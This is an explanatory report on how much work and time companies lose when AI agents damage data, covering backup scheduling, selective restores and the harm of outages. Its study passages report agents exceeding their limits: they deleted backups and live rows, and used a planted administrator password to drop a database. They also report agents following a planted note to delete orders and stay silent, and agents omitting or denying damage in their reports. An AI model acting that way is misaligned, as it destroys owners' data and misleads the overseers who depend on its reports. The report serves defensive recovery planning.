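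The researchers added the drill for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing the first results, because the original runs did not include a working recovery step. They reset each engine, replayed the agent's successful commands and then tried to recover. The total is 431 because they left out one ClickHouse trial, which had also lost data, when its replay did not match the original run.

Apache Cassandra recovered so well because it takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. The snapshot is made of hard links, which are second names for existing files. When Cassandra deletes the table's files under their usual names, the contents stay on the disk under the second names, and staff can load them back. Making the snapshot copies no data, so Cassandra can take one before every drop.

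Cassandra makes no such snapshot when someone deletes or updates individual rows. In separate trials where the agents had restricted access rights, the only permanent loss on Cassandra came from an update. The result of zero is therefore partly due to these agents mostly dropping or emptying whole tables, and agents that damaged single rows would have fared worse.

The snapshots also sit in the live data directory, according to AxonOps' *Cassandra Backup Procedures*. The agents in the study could not reach the server's files, but an agent that can delete those files, or the whole storage volume as happened at PocketOS, could remove the table and its snapshots together. AxonOps adds that the automatic snapshot helps only an operator who knows it exists and acts before someone clears it.

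On ClickHouse, the drill restored dropped tables. It could not reverse commands that emptied a table, deleted rows or changed values in place, and these commands account for most of the 17 remaining losses. The drill began seconds after the mistake, well within the 480 seconds for which ClickHouse keeps dropped tables by default. If someone had noticed the mistake ten minutes later, the dropped tables would have been gone too, and ClickHouse's result would have been much closer to the original 68.

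### When the agent deletes the backup

Across the nine engines, 392 trials ended in permanent loss, but in 215 of these the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. The researchers had put this copy in the same database as the original, where the agents could delete both. In 154 of the 215 trials, the task was to remove everything except five named tables, and the backup was not one of them. In the other 61, the agent dropped the backup to free up disk space.

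The original orders survived in these trials, so including them makes the headline figure look worse than it is. Only 177 trials lost original records. But deleting the backup is also damage, because the shop then has no copy if it later loses the orders table. A person tidying a database might also delete an old-looking copy, but would perhaps ask first. Kaya and colleagues advise against keeping a backup where the agent works and under the same identity.

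In 47 of the 57 Valkey trials with permanent loss, both the original and the copy were lost, and 42 of those 47 were wipes during tasks that concerned only the test system. The live data was in the database that every new connection opens by default, so an agent that forgot to switch to the test database emptied the live one. Other agents ran the command that empties every database on the server. Some of this loss comes from the test setup, because on a server that had been running longer, an older snapshot might have survived the wipe of a single database.

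Permissions only partly protected copies in the separate trials with restricted access. When the agents used accounts based on the vendors' advice for limiting access, the number of PostgreSQL trials with permanent loss fell from 59 to 22, but the number that lost original records stayed at 21. On MySQL, trials with permanent loss fell from 66 to 30, while those that lost original records fell only from 31 to 29.

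The restricted accounts could not drop tables, which protected the backup copy, but they could still delete rows from the live tables. In the free-space task, some agents deleted rows after the engine rejected their commands to drop or empty a table. On Valkey and Kafka, the restricted accounts could not run the commands that caused most of the losses, and no trial lost original records.

A restricted account protects a copy only as long as the agent cannot find credentials for a stronger account. The researchers had planted an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. In two of the restricted trials that ended in permanent loss, the agent found this password and used it, once to drop an entire MongoDB database and once to delete the backup copy of the orders on OpenSearch. The deletion at PocketOS also began with a credential the agent had found. An assessment of which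 copies an agent can destroy therefore has to include every credential the agent can read, as well as the one it was given.

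## How much work a restore loses

When a copy survives, how much work a restore loses depends on the backup schedule and how long the damage goes unnoticed.

### What the backup schedule allows

Suppose a company starts a backup every D hours, and staff can restore from it d hours later. The copy holds the data as it stood when the backup began. If damage comes just after a backup finishes, the newest copy is d hours old, so the restore loses d hours of work. If it comes just before the next backup finishes, the restore loses D + d hours. If damage is equally likely at any moment, the average loss is D/2 + d hours.

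If a daily backup takes two hours, a restore loses between 2 and 26 hours of work, with an average of 14. The company can therefore miss a 24-hour RPO even if every backup succeeds, because the loss exceeds 24 hours whenever damage occurs while a backup is running, which is two hours in every 24. To meet the RPO, it would need to start a backup at least every 22 hours. Every 12 hours would be more practical, since a 22-hour cycle would start at a different time each day.

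We have assumed so far that the online shop's 02:00 backup is ready at once. If the backup takes two hours to finish, a deletion at 02:30 loses 24.5 hours of orders instead of half an hour, because staff have to restore from the previous night's copy.

*What is the Difference Between RPO and RTO?* (Singh, 2021), on the website of the backup company Druva, gives the same worst case and adds that one failed backup can double the potential loss. With the daily schedule, one failure raises the worst case from 26 hours to 50.

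A company can look for such gaps in its own backup history. The database consultant Brent Ozar describes a script that finds the longest time between two successful backups. In the example, a server backs up its change log every 15 minutes, but the backup storage is offline from 9:10 to 9:40. The last good backup is at 9:00 and the next at 9:45, so a crash at 9:44 would lose 44 minutes of work, almost three times the backup interval.

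### Archiving the change log

A server can copy its change log to safe storage much more often than it can make a full backup, because the log contains only what changed. How much work a point-in-time recovery loses then depends on how recent the last archived change is.

PostgreSQL writes its log in files that are normally 16 MB and archives each one when it is complete. On a quiet server, a file can take a long time to fill, according to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for the database's settings. An administrator can set a time limit after which the server closes the current file anyway. PostgreSQL's documentation describes a limit of about a minute as reasonable. A much shorter limit would waste storage, because files closed early still take up their full size. Even at one minute, a server with little to record can produce 1,440 files a day, or about 23 GB.

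*All Your GUCs in a Row*, a blog post about this setting, treats the limit as the most data a company can lose, though the time needed to copy the file adds a little to the loss. It recommends 60 seconds for most systems. Companies that cannot tolerate losing a minute of data should stream their changes continuously to another machine.

With a one-minute limit, the shop would lose about a minute of orders instead of 13 hours' worth if the agent deleted the orders table at 15:00. It might lose none, because the limit matters mainly when the server's own disk is gone, as at PocketOS. If the agent has only dropped a table, the newest part of the log is still on the server, and staff can archive it before they start the restore.

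PostgreSQL pauses by default when the replay reaches the point that staff chose, so that they can look at the data. If that point is too early, they can continue to a later one.

### Damage that nobody notices

Staff notice a missing orders table quickly because the shop stops working. Suppose instead that the agent silently changes some prices on Monday at 15:00. The shop keeps selling, and staff don't notice the wrong prices until Thursday at 15:00. The last clean backup is from Monday at 02:00, so a full restore loses 85 hours of work, 13 from before the damage and 72 from after it.

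Only the first 13 hours count towards the actual recovery point, so the shop would have met its 24-hour RPO but lost three and a half days of work. The work lost in a full restore is the actual recovery point plus the detection delay, plus any further time people keep working before staff stop the system. A change log helps much less here than with the deleted table, because replaying it to just before 15:00 on Monday recovers the first 13 hours of work but none from the next 72.

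The clean copy may also have expired. If the shop keeps backups for only 48 hours, the ones left on Thursday afternoon are from 02:00 on Wednesday and Thursday, and both contain the wrong prices. To be sure of having a clean copy, the shop must keep backups for at least the detection delay plus one backup interval, which is 96 hours here.

The newest copy can therefore be the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent editing a document. One saved state, checkpoint A, holds an approved version, and a later one, checkpoint B, holds an edit that failed a check. A program that always restores the newest checkpoint picks B. In the paper's tests, an agent could restore the wrong checkpoint exactly and still finish the task correctly, so neither the exact restore nor the correct result revealed the wrong choice.

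Long computations have the same problem when an error is not detected at once. *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) describes an error that happens just before a checkpoint and is detected just after it. The new checkpoint already contains the error, so the computation has to return to the previous one. Keeping two checkpoints is enough if detection never takes longer than the interval between checkpoints. By the same reasoning, the shop needs four daily copies if detection can take three days.

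When storage limits the number of copies, backing up more often can make recovery harder, because the copies cover a shorter period and an error may be detected only after the last clean one is gone. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) study errors whose detection delay varies at random. For a fixed number of checkpoints, they calculate the shortest interval between them that keeps this risk acceptable.

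Suppose a shop can store 14 copies and the time to detect damage is exponentially distributed with a mean of 24 hours. Hourly copies would reach back at most 14 hours, so more than half the time no clean copy would be left. Daily copies would reach back about two weeks, so this would almost never happen. Mixed schedules, such as Railway's daily, weekly and monthly backups, are a compromise between frequent copies and a long history.

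It is unclear how long silent damage by agents usually goes unnoticed. Crane noticed the PocketOS deletion quickly, but that deletion had stopped the service. Experience with ordinary software suggests subtler damage can take much longer to find. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from its book on running large services, reports a study of 19 data recoveries at the company. The hardest involved small-scale corruption or deletion that staff discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live. In a talk to engineers, Skorikov (2021) gives the same range for outdated or corrupted data.

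In one of the chapter's examples, a new version of a Google Music program that removes deleted songs first ran on 6 February 2012. On 6 March, a user reported that some tracks no longer played. Two days later, engineers found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users.

Automatic checks can shorten the delay. According to Google, Gmail's checks take no more than 24 hours to find bugs that make stored data inconsistent. A similar check might have caught the shop's wrong prices on Tuesday, for instance by flagging any price that had halved overnight. It would not catch a wrong price that looks plausible.

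### Restoring only what the agent damaged

The shop's staff can restore Monday's backup on a separate machine and copy only the prices into the live database, which keeps all the orders placed since Monday. The shop then loses only the legitimate price changes made since the backup. It still has to compensate for orders that customers placed at wrong prices.

Google recovered the lost music this way, restoring 436,223 tracks from tape instead of rolling the service back a month. The program had deleted about 161,000 others before they were backed up. Most of these came from Google's own store, which still had the originals, and the company asked affected users' devices to upload the rest again. As a result, much less work was lost than the detection delay suggests.

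A selective restore gets harder when people or programs have used the bad data. Google warns that staff may have to restore different parts of the data to different points in time, and that merging old data with current data makes a restore much more complicated.

*AI Resilience Part 5*, a blog post by the backup vendor HYCU, gives an invented example in which an agent wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity. The change affects a forecast and a staffing plan in two other systems. The sales team notices an hour later. By then, a colleague has added notes about a customer meeting, and restoring the old record may erase them.

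*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested selective restores on agents that change their own prompts, tools and settings. In each of 300 tasks, the agent made one change, a legitimate change followed, and the recovery had to undo only the first.

| Recovery method | Later change to a different part | Later change to the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved state | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
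| Restore only the values the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run a recovery program that a language model wrote | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros follow from the test's design, since returning everything to an earlier state always removes later changes. The second column is more informative. When both changes affected the same part, such as two items in one list, the simple selective method worked only about half the time. The paper's own method, recovery programs, never succeeded where the simple method failed.

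### When someone else has edited the file

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) is mainly about a five-level scale of reversibility, but it also reports a test of what happens to other people's edits when someone undoes an agent's change to a file. The test covered three ways of undoing the change in four situations, using four versions of a text file that differed only in their characters and line endings, for a total of 48 observations.

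The first method always restored the saved original. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, then removes the agent's changes and keeps everyone else's. The results were the same for all four files in every case.

| Situation | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
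|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edited the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone later edited another paragraph | Later work erased | No restore, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone later edited the same line | Later work erased | No restore, later work kept | No restore, later work kept |
| Saving the original failed beforehand | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked |

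The 48 observations amount to far fewer independent tests, because the files were so similar and the last row repeats one result three times. Nobody edited a file during its recovery. The experiment shows how these methods behave, but not how often people's edits overlap in practice. I expect overlaps to be more common in a shared settings file than in a long document.

When a method skips the restore, the agent's mistake stays in place until a person fixes it. No later work is lost, but recovery takes longer.

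Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in databases and program code. In one test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but it also erased the new row. This deletion would pass a recovery drill that only compares the restored data with the original.

In another test, the agent saved a change to a code project, and then a colleague saved one. The usual command for undoing the last change removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

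A conditional update avoided this in the database by restoring a row's old value only if the row still held the value the agent had written. The shop could repair its prices this way, resetting those that still had the agent's value and keeping any that staff had since corrected.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Sometimes the damage is too widespread for a selective restore, or nobody knows exactly what the agent changed. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a design that rolls everything back and still recovers later work. Brown and Patterson designed it for mistakes by the people who run computer systems and tested it on an e-mail server.

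In their method, the operator first rewinds the whole system, including the operating system, to a moment before the damage. The operator then repairs it by making whatever changes will stop the problem from happening again. Finally, the system replays users' logged requests, delivering the missing e-mails and repeating what users did in their mailboxes.

The log records users' requests, such as deleting a particular message. A program between the users and the server records each request before the server handles it. A database's change log instead contains only the resulting changes to the data, so if the shop replayed it past Monday at 15:00, the wrong prices would come back, along with the order totals based on them. Replaying the customers' requests after fixing the prices would produce new totals based on the corrected prices.

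But those customers had already seen the old totals. Brown and Patterson's program compares what each user first saw with what the replay produces and compensates for important differences, usually by putting a message in the user's mailbox explaining and apologising. If a later request, such as deleting a message after reading it, may have depended on something that has changed, the program can cancel the request and notify the user.

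The storage requirements were modest even in 2003. After correcting for a bug that filled the log with useless data, Brown and Patterson estimated 0.45 GB of log per 1,000 users a day, so one 120 GB disk could hold three weeks of requests from 10,000 users. Their storage allowed only 31 snapshots, so they kept up to 20 from the past day and spread the rest over as much as a month. This gave them frequent recent copies as well as some older ones.

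At the peak load of 10,000 users, replay ran only about 1.3 times as fast as the requests had originally arrived. Replaying 72 hours of traffic at that load would take about 55 hours, although three days of real traffic would include quieter periods. Replay therefore reduces lost work but makes recovery take longer.

The design works best if users reach the service through a small set of standard requests, such as the 13 kinds that e-mail needed. An agent's requests would have to go through the same log so that the operator could remove the harmful ones before the replay. If an agent had direct access to the database, as in the Opus 5 case, the rewind would still remove the damage, but any useful changes by the agent would also be lost because the log wouldn't contain them.

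*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's own memory. It describes a system that removes a faulty memory record and then repeats, in their original order, the steps that need correcting. The system leaves the agent's other work unchanged.

### How often to back up

A company can reduce the average loss by backing up more often, but each backup has a cost, C. Let r be the number of damaging incidents per hour and V the value of an hour's work. With a backup every D hours, the backups cost C/D per hour. The company loses D/2 hours of work per incident on average, so incidents cost rVD/2 per hour. The time d that a backup takes adds rVd per hour, but this does not depend on D and so does not affect the choice of D.

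The total is C/D + rVD/2. Shorter intervals raise the first term and lower the second, and the sum is smallest when the two are equal:

D* = √(2C / (rV))

Suppose a backup costs $4, an incident happens once every 1,000 hours (about six weeks), and an hour's work is worth $2,000. Then the best interval between backups, D*, is √(8/2), or 2 hours, and backups and lost work together cost $4 an hour. With daily backups, the total would be about $24 an hour, nearly all of it from lost work.

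If the company then introduces agents that quadruple the incident rate, the best interval falls from two hours to one, because D* is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate. Keeping the two-hour schedule would cost $10 an hour instead of $8, so being somewhat wrong about the rate isn't very expensive. This helps, because few companies could estimate r for their agents with any confidence.

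The formula comes from Young (1974), *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, which concerned long computing jobs that had to restart after a failure. Young measured checkpoints in machine time, so V cancels out and the best interval is √(2 × checkpoint time × mean time between failures). On one IBM computer, a checkpoint took 15 seconds and failures came just under 15 hours apart on average, which gave an interval of 21 minutes. Daly (2006) developed a more exact model from this result. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), people have used Young's interval for fifty years.

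Young assumed that failures occur at random, but noted that in practice they cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they have not. Agent failures probably cluster too, since an agent that misunderstands its instructions or has the wrong permissions may do similar damage again soon after a restore.

He also assumed that someone notices a failure at once. If staff always restore the whole system, an average detection delay of T hours adds rVT to the cost per hour. With the original figures and a delay of 72 hours, that is $144 an hour, compared with $4 for the best backup schedule. More frequent backups would not reduce the $144. A company whose agents can do damage that goes unnoticed should therefore probably spend any extra money on finding damage sooner or on selective restores.

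### A snapshot before each risky action

Regular backups make sense when nobody can predict the damage, but an agent's actions are partly predictable because the program that runs the agent receives each command before carrying it out. The program can take a snapshot just before a risky command. If that command does the damage, the actual recovery point is close to zero, however old the last regular backup is. The University of Washington's *Data Integrity* lecture slides recommend such on-demand backups before a risky update.

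A snapshot is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average. At the same $4 per snapshot and $2,000 per lost hour, a company with a daily backup that takes two hours loses 14 hours per incident on average, or $28,000, so a snapshot is worth taking if the command has more than a 1 in 7,000 chance of doing damage. If the company already has instant backups every two hours, the average loss is one hour and the threshold is 1 in 500.

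The program still has to detect the risky command. The agent at PocketOS was working on a routine task when it deleted the volume, so a rule based only on the task would have missed it. Taking a snapshot before every change avoids this problem if snapshots take little enough time and storage. In PostgreSQL, an administrator who already archives the change log can add a named restore point to it without making a new copy of the data.

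*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that records each file change along with the file's previous content, so a user can undo the change with one command. The undo list holds the last 50 operations and covers only changes the agent makes through its own file tools. OpenDev also takes a snapshot at every step that modifies files.

If OpenDev cannot write its undo log to disk, the agent carries on. In the setup that Waghmare and Sufi tested, an edit goes ahead only if the program confirms that it saved the original. Their rule is safer but can hold up work when the backup storage has a problem.

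A snapshot from just before the damage records exactly what the data looked like before the agent changed it, which both a three-way merge and a conditional update need. It does not shorten the detection delay, so if staff restore it in full three days later, they lose three days of work.

### Hours and records

All these formulas measure the loss in hours and give every hour equal weight. Suppose the shop receives 2 orders an hour from midnight to 08:00, 20 an hour from 08:00 to 20:00, and 5 an hour from 20:00 to midnight, or 276 orders a day. With an instant daily backup, the average loss is 12 hours whenever the backup runs. But the shop loses about 134 orders on average if the backup runs at 02:00, and about 89 if it runs at 20:00, just after the busy period.

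The recovery point in hours would not show this improvement. Many companies back up at night because the system is quiet, but that leaves the day's orders without a copy until the next backup. The figures are also calculated as if damage were equally likely at any hour, so the average loss would be different if the shop's agents worked mainly in the afternoon.

Change logs have the opposite problem, because they can limit how much data a restore loses without limiting how much time it loses. In *9.2 documentation/configuration question*, a post on a PostgreSQL mailing list, David J. points out that the archive is never more than one 16 MB file behind the server, but that without a time limit those 16 MB can cover any length of time. They might hold several days of changes on a quiet server and only a few seconds of changes on a busy one. A company that wants to limit how many records it loses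 could therefore start a backup after every hundred orders instead of every few hours.

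## How long recovery takes and when the delay does lasting harm

Backup schedules and change logs determine how much work a restore loses, but they explain only part of how long recovery takes. When the online shop's agent deleted the orders table at 15:00, staff needed until 21:30 to reopen. Copying the data back probably took a small part of those 6.5 hours. The rest went to noticing the problem, investigating, waiting for access and checking the result.

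### The stages of a recovery

Staff have to notice the damage, find out what the agent changed, obtain a copy, transfer it to a working machine, replay the change log if they have one, and check the result. The actual recovery time ends when the service works again, but staff still have to catch up on the work that piled up. The table gives an invented but plausible breakdown of the shop's 6.5 hours for a 50 GB database, and shows what would change with 10 TB.

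| Stage | What its length mainly depends on | 50 GB | 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the damage | Monitoring, and whether anything visibly stops | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Finding out what changed | Logs, and how many systems the agent could reach | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Obtaining a copy | Who holds it and how quickly they respond | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Transferring the copy | Data volume and transfer speed | 2 minutes | 5.6 hours |
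| Replaying the change log | How much changed since the backup | No log | No log |
| Checking the result | Data volume, and how many people can check | 3 hours | 3 hours or more |
| Actual recovery time | | 6.5 hours | 12 hours or more |
| Catching up on work | The backlog, and how much spare time staff have | After reopening | After reopening |

At 500 MB per second, 10 TB takes 20,000 seconds to transfer, or 5.6 hours, not counting any checking. Four parallel transfers would cut this to 1.4 hours if the storage and network could keep up. For the 50 GB database, faster equipment would save less than two minutes.

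In small systems, the slowest stage of recovery is often waiting for other people, as it was for Grigorev and Crane, who depended on copies held by AWS and Railway.

Replay time depends on how much has changed since the last full backup. Suppose a company makes a full backup every Sunday, archives its change log every minute, and can replay changes ten times as fast as they arrived. If an agent deletes the database the following Saturday, replaying six days of changes takes 14.4 hours. With daily full backups, it would take at most 2.4 hours. The company loses about a minute of work under either schedule, so comparing recovery points would not reveal the difference in replay time.

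Staff can save time by overlapping the stages, for example by starting the transfer while colleagues are still investigating, but they then have to choose a backup before they know when the damage began. If the shop starts transferring Thursday's backup and then learns that only Monday's has the right prices, it has to restart with Monday's. With 10 TB of data, it could lose up to 5.6 hours.

Catching up falls outside the actual recovery time but counts towards the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD). Suppose staff are normally busy for a share u of their time, and all the work that arrives during an outage of H hours waits for them. They can then clear the backlog only in their spare time, which takes

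H × u / (1 − u) hours.

If staff are busy 80% of the time, the backlog from a 6.5-hour outage takes another 26 hours to clear. At 95%, it takes more than five days. Overtime would shorten this, as would customers giving up and going elsewhere.

By the formula, Snedaker's three-day MTD with a one-day RTO works only if staff are normally busy no more than two-thirds of the time. If they are busy 80% of the time, the longest outage that fits within the three-day MTD is 14.4 hours.

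### Finding out what an agent did

An agent can do damage in seconds, so staff are unlikely to stop it halfway. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the median trial in the database study by Kaya and colleagues lasted 11 seconds.

An agent may also change several systems in one session, because one credential can give access to databases, file storage and cloud servers. Each system has its own logs and perhaps its own administrator. Staff who quickly find a missing table may overlook a changed setting in another system.

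Searching the logs for the agent's own account can miss changes too. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted access, the agent ran commands with an administrator's credential that the researchers had planted, and in 22 of those trials it changed something. A real database would probably have logged those commands under the administrator's name.

Relying on the agent's report would save staff time, but 149 of the 739 trials in which agents did damage ended without a usable account of it. In 123 of these, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had used up its limit of 15 turns. In the other 26, the agent left the change out of its report or denied it.

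At least 26 of the 616 written reports were misleading. The researchers' software flagged 49 reports, and the researchers read those and found 23 accurate. They did not reread the other 567, some of which may also be misleading. However, the agents ran on small models, and a commercial agent with more turns would probably finish its report more often.

Without a report, staff are in the same position as after any other accident, but a false report can be worse because they may act on it, as Lemkin nearly did in the Replit case.

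Someone else may also have told the agent not to mention what it did. In one task, Kaya and colleagues planted a support note telling automated assistants to delete all cancelled orders and not mention it. On ClickHouse, MySQL, PostgreSQL and SQLite, agents that read the note deleted the orders in 35% to 48% of trials.

Kaya and colleagues advise operators to compare the database before and after the incident instead of trusting the report. Their own software did this after every trial. On a real system, staff need a copy from before the damage, so with a 10 TB backup in remote storage the comparison could start only after the 5.6-hour transfer. A snapshot on the same storage would avoid that wait. The comparison also lists every legitimate change since the copy, which makes for a long list if the shop has been taking orders for three days. A log of the commands the agent ran is quicker to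 start with, provided the program running the agent wrote the log and not the agent itself.

### What a restore leaves behind

Staff may also have to remove things that a restore leaves behind, such as the administrator account that survived on MySQL and MariaDB in the scripted trials. PostgreSQL's point-in-time restore did remove that account. MySQL's export tool has an option to include user accounts, but restoring the export replaces only the accounts in it, so an account created after the export would still survive.

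Bartock and colleagues warn that an attacker who still controls an account after a recovery can repeat the damage. They recommend finding out how the attacker keeps access before starting the full recovery. An agent that made a mistake is usually not trying to hide, so staff can probably begin sooner. But its session may still be running, and its credentials still work. Staff should therefore stop the agent and replace every credential it could read before they start the restore.

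### When many systems fail at once

The recovery times so far assume that staff can start work on a damaged system at once. If several systems fail together, some have to wait. Suppose an agent damages 400 systems, each takes 6 hours to restore, and staff can restore 10 at a time. The work takes 40 rounds, so the last systems return after 240 hours, or ten days. The average system returns after 123 hours. In general, restoring N systems k at a time, at t hours each, takes N/k × t hours, with N/k rounded up.

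A recovery drill on one of these systems would show an actual recovery time of 6 hours, so the owner would conclude that an RTO of 24 hours left plenty of time. In the real incident, only 40 of the 400 systems would meet the target.

The order in which staff restore systems also matters. If 40 of the systems serve half of all users and staff restore them first, half the users have service again within 24 hours. Restoring systems in a random order would take about 120 hours to reach the same number of users.

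Staff cannot always choose which systems to recover first. Bartock and colleagues note that a company often has to recover its login server before its files and messaging. If the 400 systems formed three layers, each depending on the one below, recovery would take at least 18 hours even with unlimited staff.

Agents could make such simultaneous failures more common, because copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes. When Kaya and colleagues ran a task three times with the same model, either all three runs permanently lost protected records or none did in 94% to 96% of cases. If a company gives the same badly worded task to an agent in each of its 400 offices, many of the agents may fail in the same hour.

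The software company Atlassian (2022) published a detailed review of a mass deletion that its staff caused by running a script, with no AI agent involved. The script was supposed to remove an old app from customers' sites, but one team had given another the site identifiers instead of the app identifiers. The deletion command accepted both kinds and gave no warning. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April 2022, the script deleted 883 sites, about one every 1.6 seconds.

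Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the script used a standard deletion process. A customer reported the problem at 07:46. Stopping the script then would have saved about 575 sites, assuming it ran at a steady pace. The company began its incident process at 08:17, after the script had finished. Damage by an agent could escape monitoring for the same reason, since agents often have permission to run the commands that cause it.

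Atlassian could restore a single deleted site but had no process for restoring hundreds at once. Each data store held many customers' data, and customers whose sites had not been deleted were still using it, so engineers had to extract the deleted data piece by piece. This selective restore protected the other customers' work but took much longer than a full restore would have.

At first, engineers replaced each deleted site with a new one that had new identifiers, but many other systems still referred to the old identifiers. Restoring each batch took about 70 steps and 48 hours, and at that rate the company would have needed three weeks. On 9 April, engineers proposed reusing the old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps. Restoring a site then took about 12 hours, and staff restored the last 771 sites between 14 and 17 April. To finish in four days, they must have worked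 on about 100 sites at a time.

The first 112 sites restored held 53% of the affected users, which meant many users regained service before most sites were restored. More than 450 support engineers tested the restored sites, and customers then checked their own.

The script had also deleted contact details that Atlassian needed to reach affected customers. Those customers could not use the normal support form because it required a valid site address. Atlassian took days to rebuild a reliable contact list. An agent that deletes a customer database could cause the same problem for a smaller company.

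Atlassian lost at most five minutes of data in its April 2022 outage, well within its RPO of one hour. It had first restored some databases for 57 customers to an earlier point, but an audit found the error and the company recovered the rest of the data. Atlassian missed its RTO, with some customers losing access to their sites for up to 14 days. Its current data management page lists an RTO of 6 hours, and if the same target applied in 2022, the longest outage was 56 times as long as the target. In a follow-up, Atlassian (2022) announced quarterly deletion drills, with the first to be as large as the April incident.

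Smaller organisations have fewer people to work through a queue of recovery tasks. KFF Health News' *What One Hospital’s Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients* describes an Indiana hospital whose small IT team spent months recovering from an attack in October 2021.

### When the data comes back too late

Most harm from an outage grows with each hour, but some happens at a particular moment and cannot be undone. Suppose the shop is bidding for a contract and bids close at noon. An agent deletes the bid at 10:00, and staff restore every file by 14:00. The outcome is (0 hours, 4 hours), which looks close to a full reversal, but the shop has lost its chance at the contract. If the agent had deleted the bid at 18:00 the evening before, the only harm would have been an evening spent on recovery.

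An MTD is meant to mark this kind of threshold. Once an outage passes it, the data may still be recoverable, but the business may have failed, the deadline passed or the patient died. A single figure can also be too simple. In the bid example, the shop could tolerate only two hours of downtime that morning but much longer on most others.

The best evidence that downtime can cause permanent harm comes from hospitals hit by ransomware, which is software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. Criminals rather than AI agents caused these outages, but staff lost access to the same kinds of records and equipment that an agent's mistake could make unavailable.

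*Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026; abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*, 2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%.

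An earlier version, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces*, explains the design in more detail. It covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021 and compares patients who were in hospital on the day of the attack with patients who had left in the five weeks before. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home. To isolate the effect of the attack, the researchers made the same comparison at other hospitals in the same state and subtracted that difference, so what remains should be the attack's effect.

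In that version, deaths in hospital rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 21%. The P value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this estimate is weak on its own. When the comparison group was hospitals attacked later, the rise was 1.2 points, or 36%. In the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, the rise was between 1.28 and 1.87 points. If the outages caused the extra deaths, we would expect a larger rise where disruption was worse, as happened here.

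McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died may therefore have been close to death already, and the outage may have shortened their lives by weeks. Alternatively, the 30-day figures may vary too much to show a small effect.

Outages can also harm patients at other hospitals. In May 2021, ransomware left a group of four hospitals in San Diego without its electronic records for a month. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* found that at neighbouring emergency departments, the median stay of admitted patients rose from 614 to 822 minutes and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47.

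Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, studied cardiac arrests at two neighbouring hospitals before, during and after a ransomware attack. Among patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, 4 of 10 survived with good brain function in the four weeks before the attack, 1 of 22 during it, and 5 of 12 in the four weeks afterwards. The numbers are small, and the researchers could not confirm that ambulance diversions caused the drop in survival because they lacked complete data on how long ambulances took.

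McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals across all 74 attacks. Both results can be right, because cardiac arrest must be treated within minutes, and a few such patients hardly affect an average over everyone admitted.

### Whether most outages are merely inconvenient

There is good evidence that these cases are extreme and that most outages only annoy people. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and someone had to repair each one by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospital systems from the internet and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the services whose recovery they timed, 58% were back within six hours, and 8% were out for more than 48 hours.

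The researchers then examined 1,098 disrupted services and classed 239 of them as directly related to patients, such as systems for viewing scans or monitoring unborn babies. More than half were unrelated to care, such as donation pages, or could not be identified. Most of the outages were short, but Tully and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients, so their study cannot rule out harm.

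Even ransomware kills only a small share of patients. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital is still very unlikely during an attack. According to SecureWorld (2024), about 3 in 100 Medicare patients in hospital normally die, compared with 4 in 100 during an attack, and the attacks from 2016 to 2021 killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients. That is less than one death per attack across 74 attacks, although the count leaves out patients not on Medicare.

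Individual cases do little to establish whether a delay caused lasting harm. In 2020, a patient died while being transferred from a German hospital hit by ransomware. Police investigated, but TechSpot's *Ransomware attacks on hospitals impact patients with longer stays* reports that the authorities thought the patient would probably have died anyway. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a lawsuit over a baby who died after being born at an Alabama hospital during an eight-day outage in 2019. The suit alleges that the outage kept the doctor from seeing signs of distress on the fetal heart monitor.

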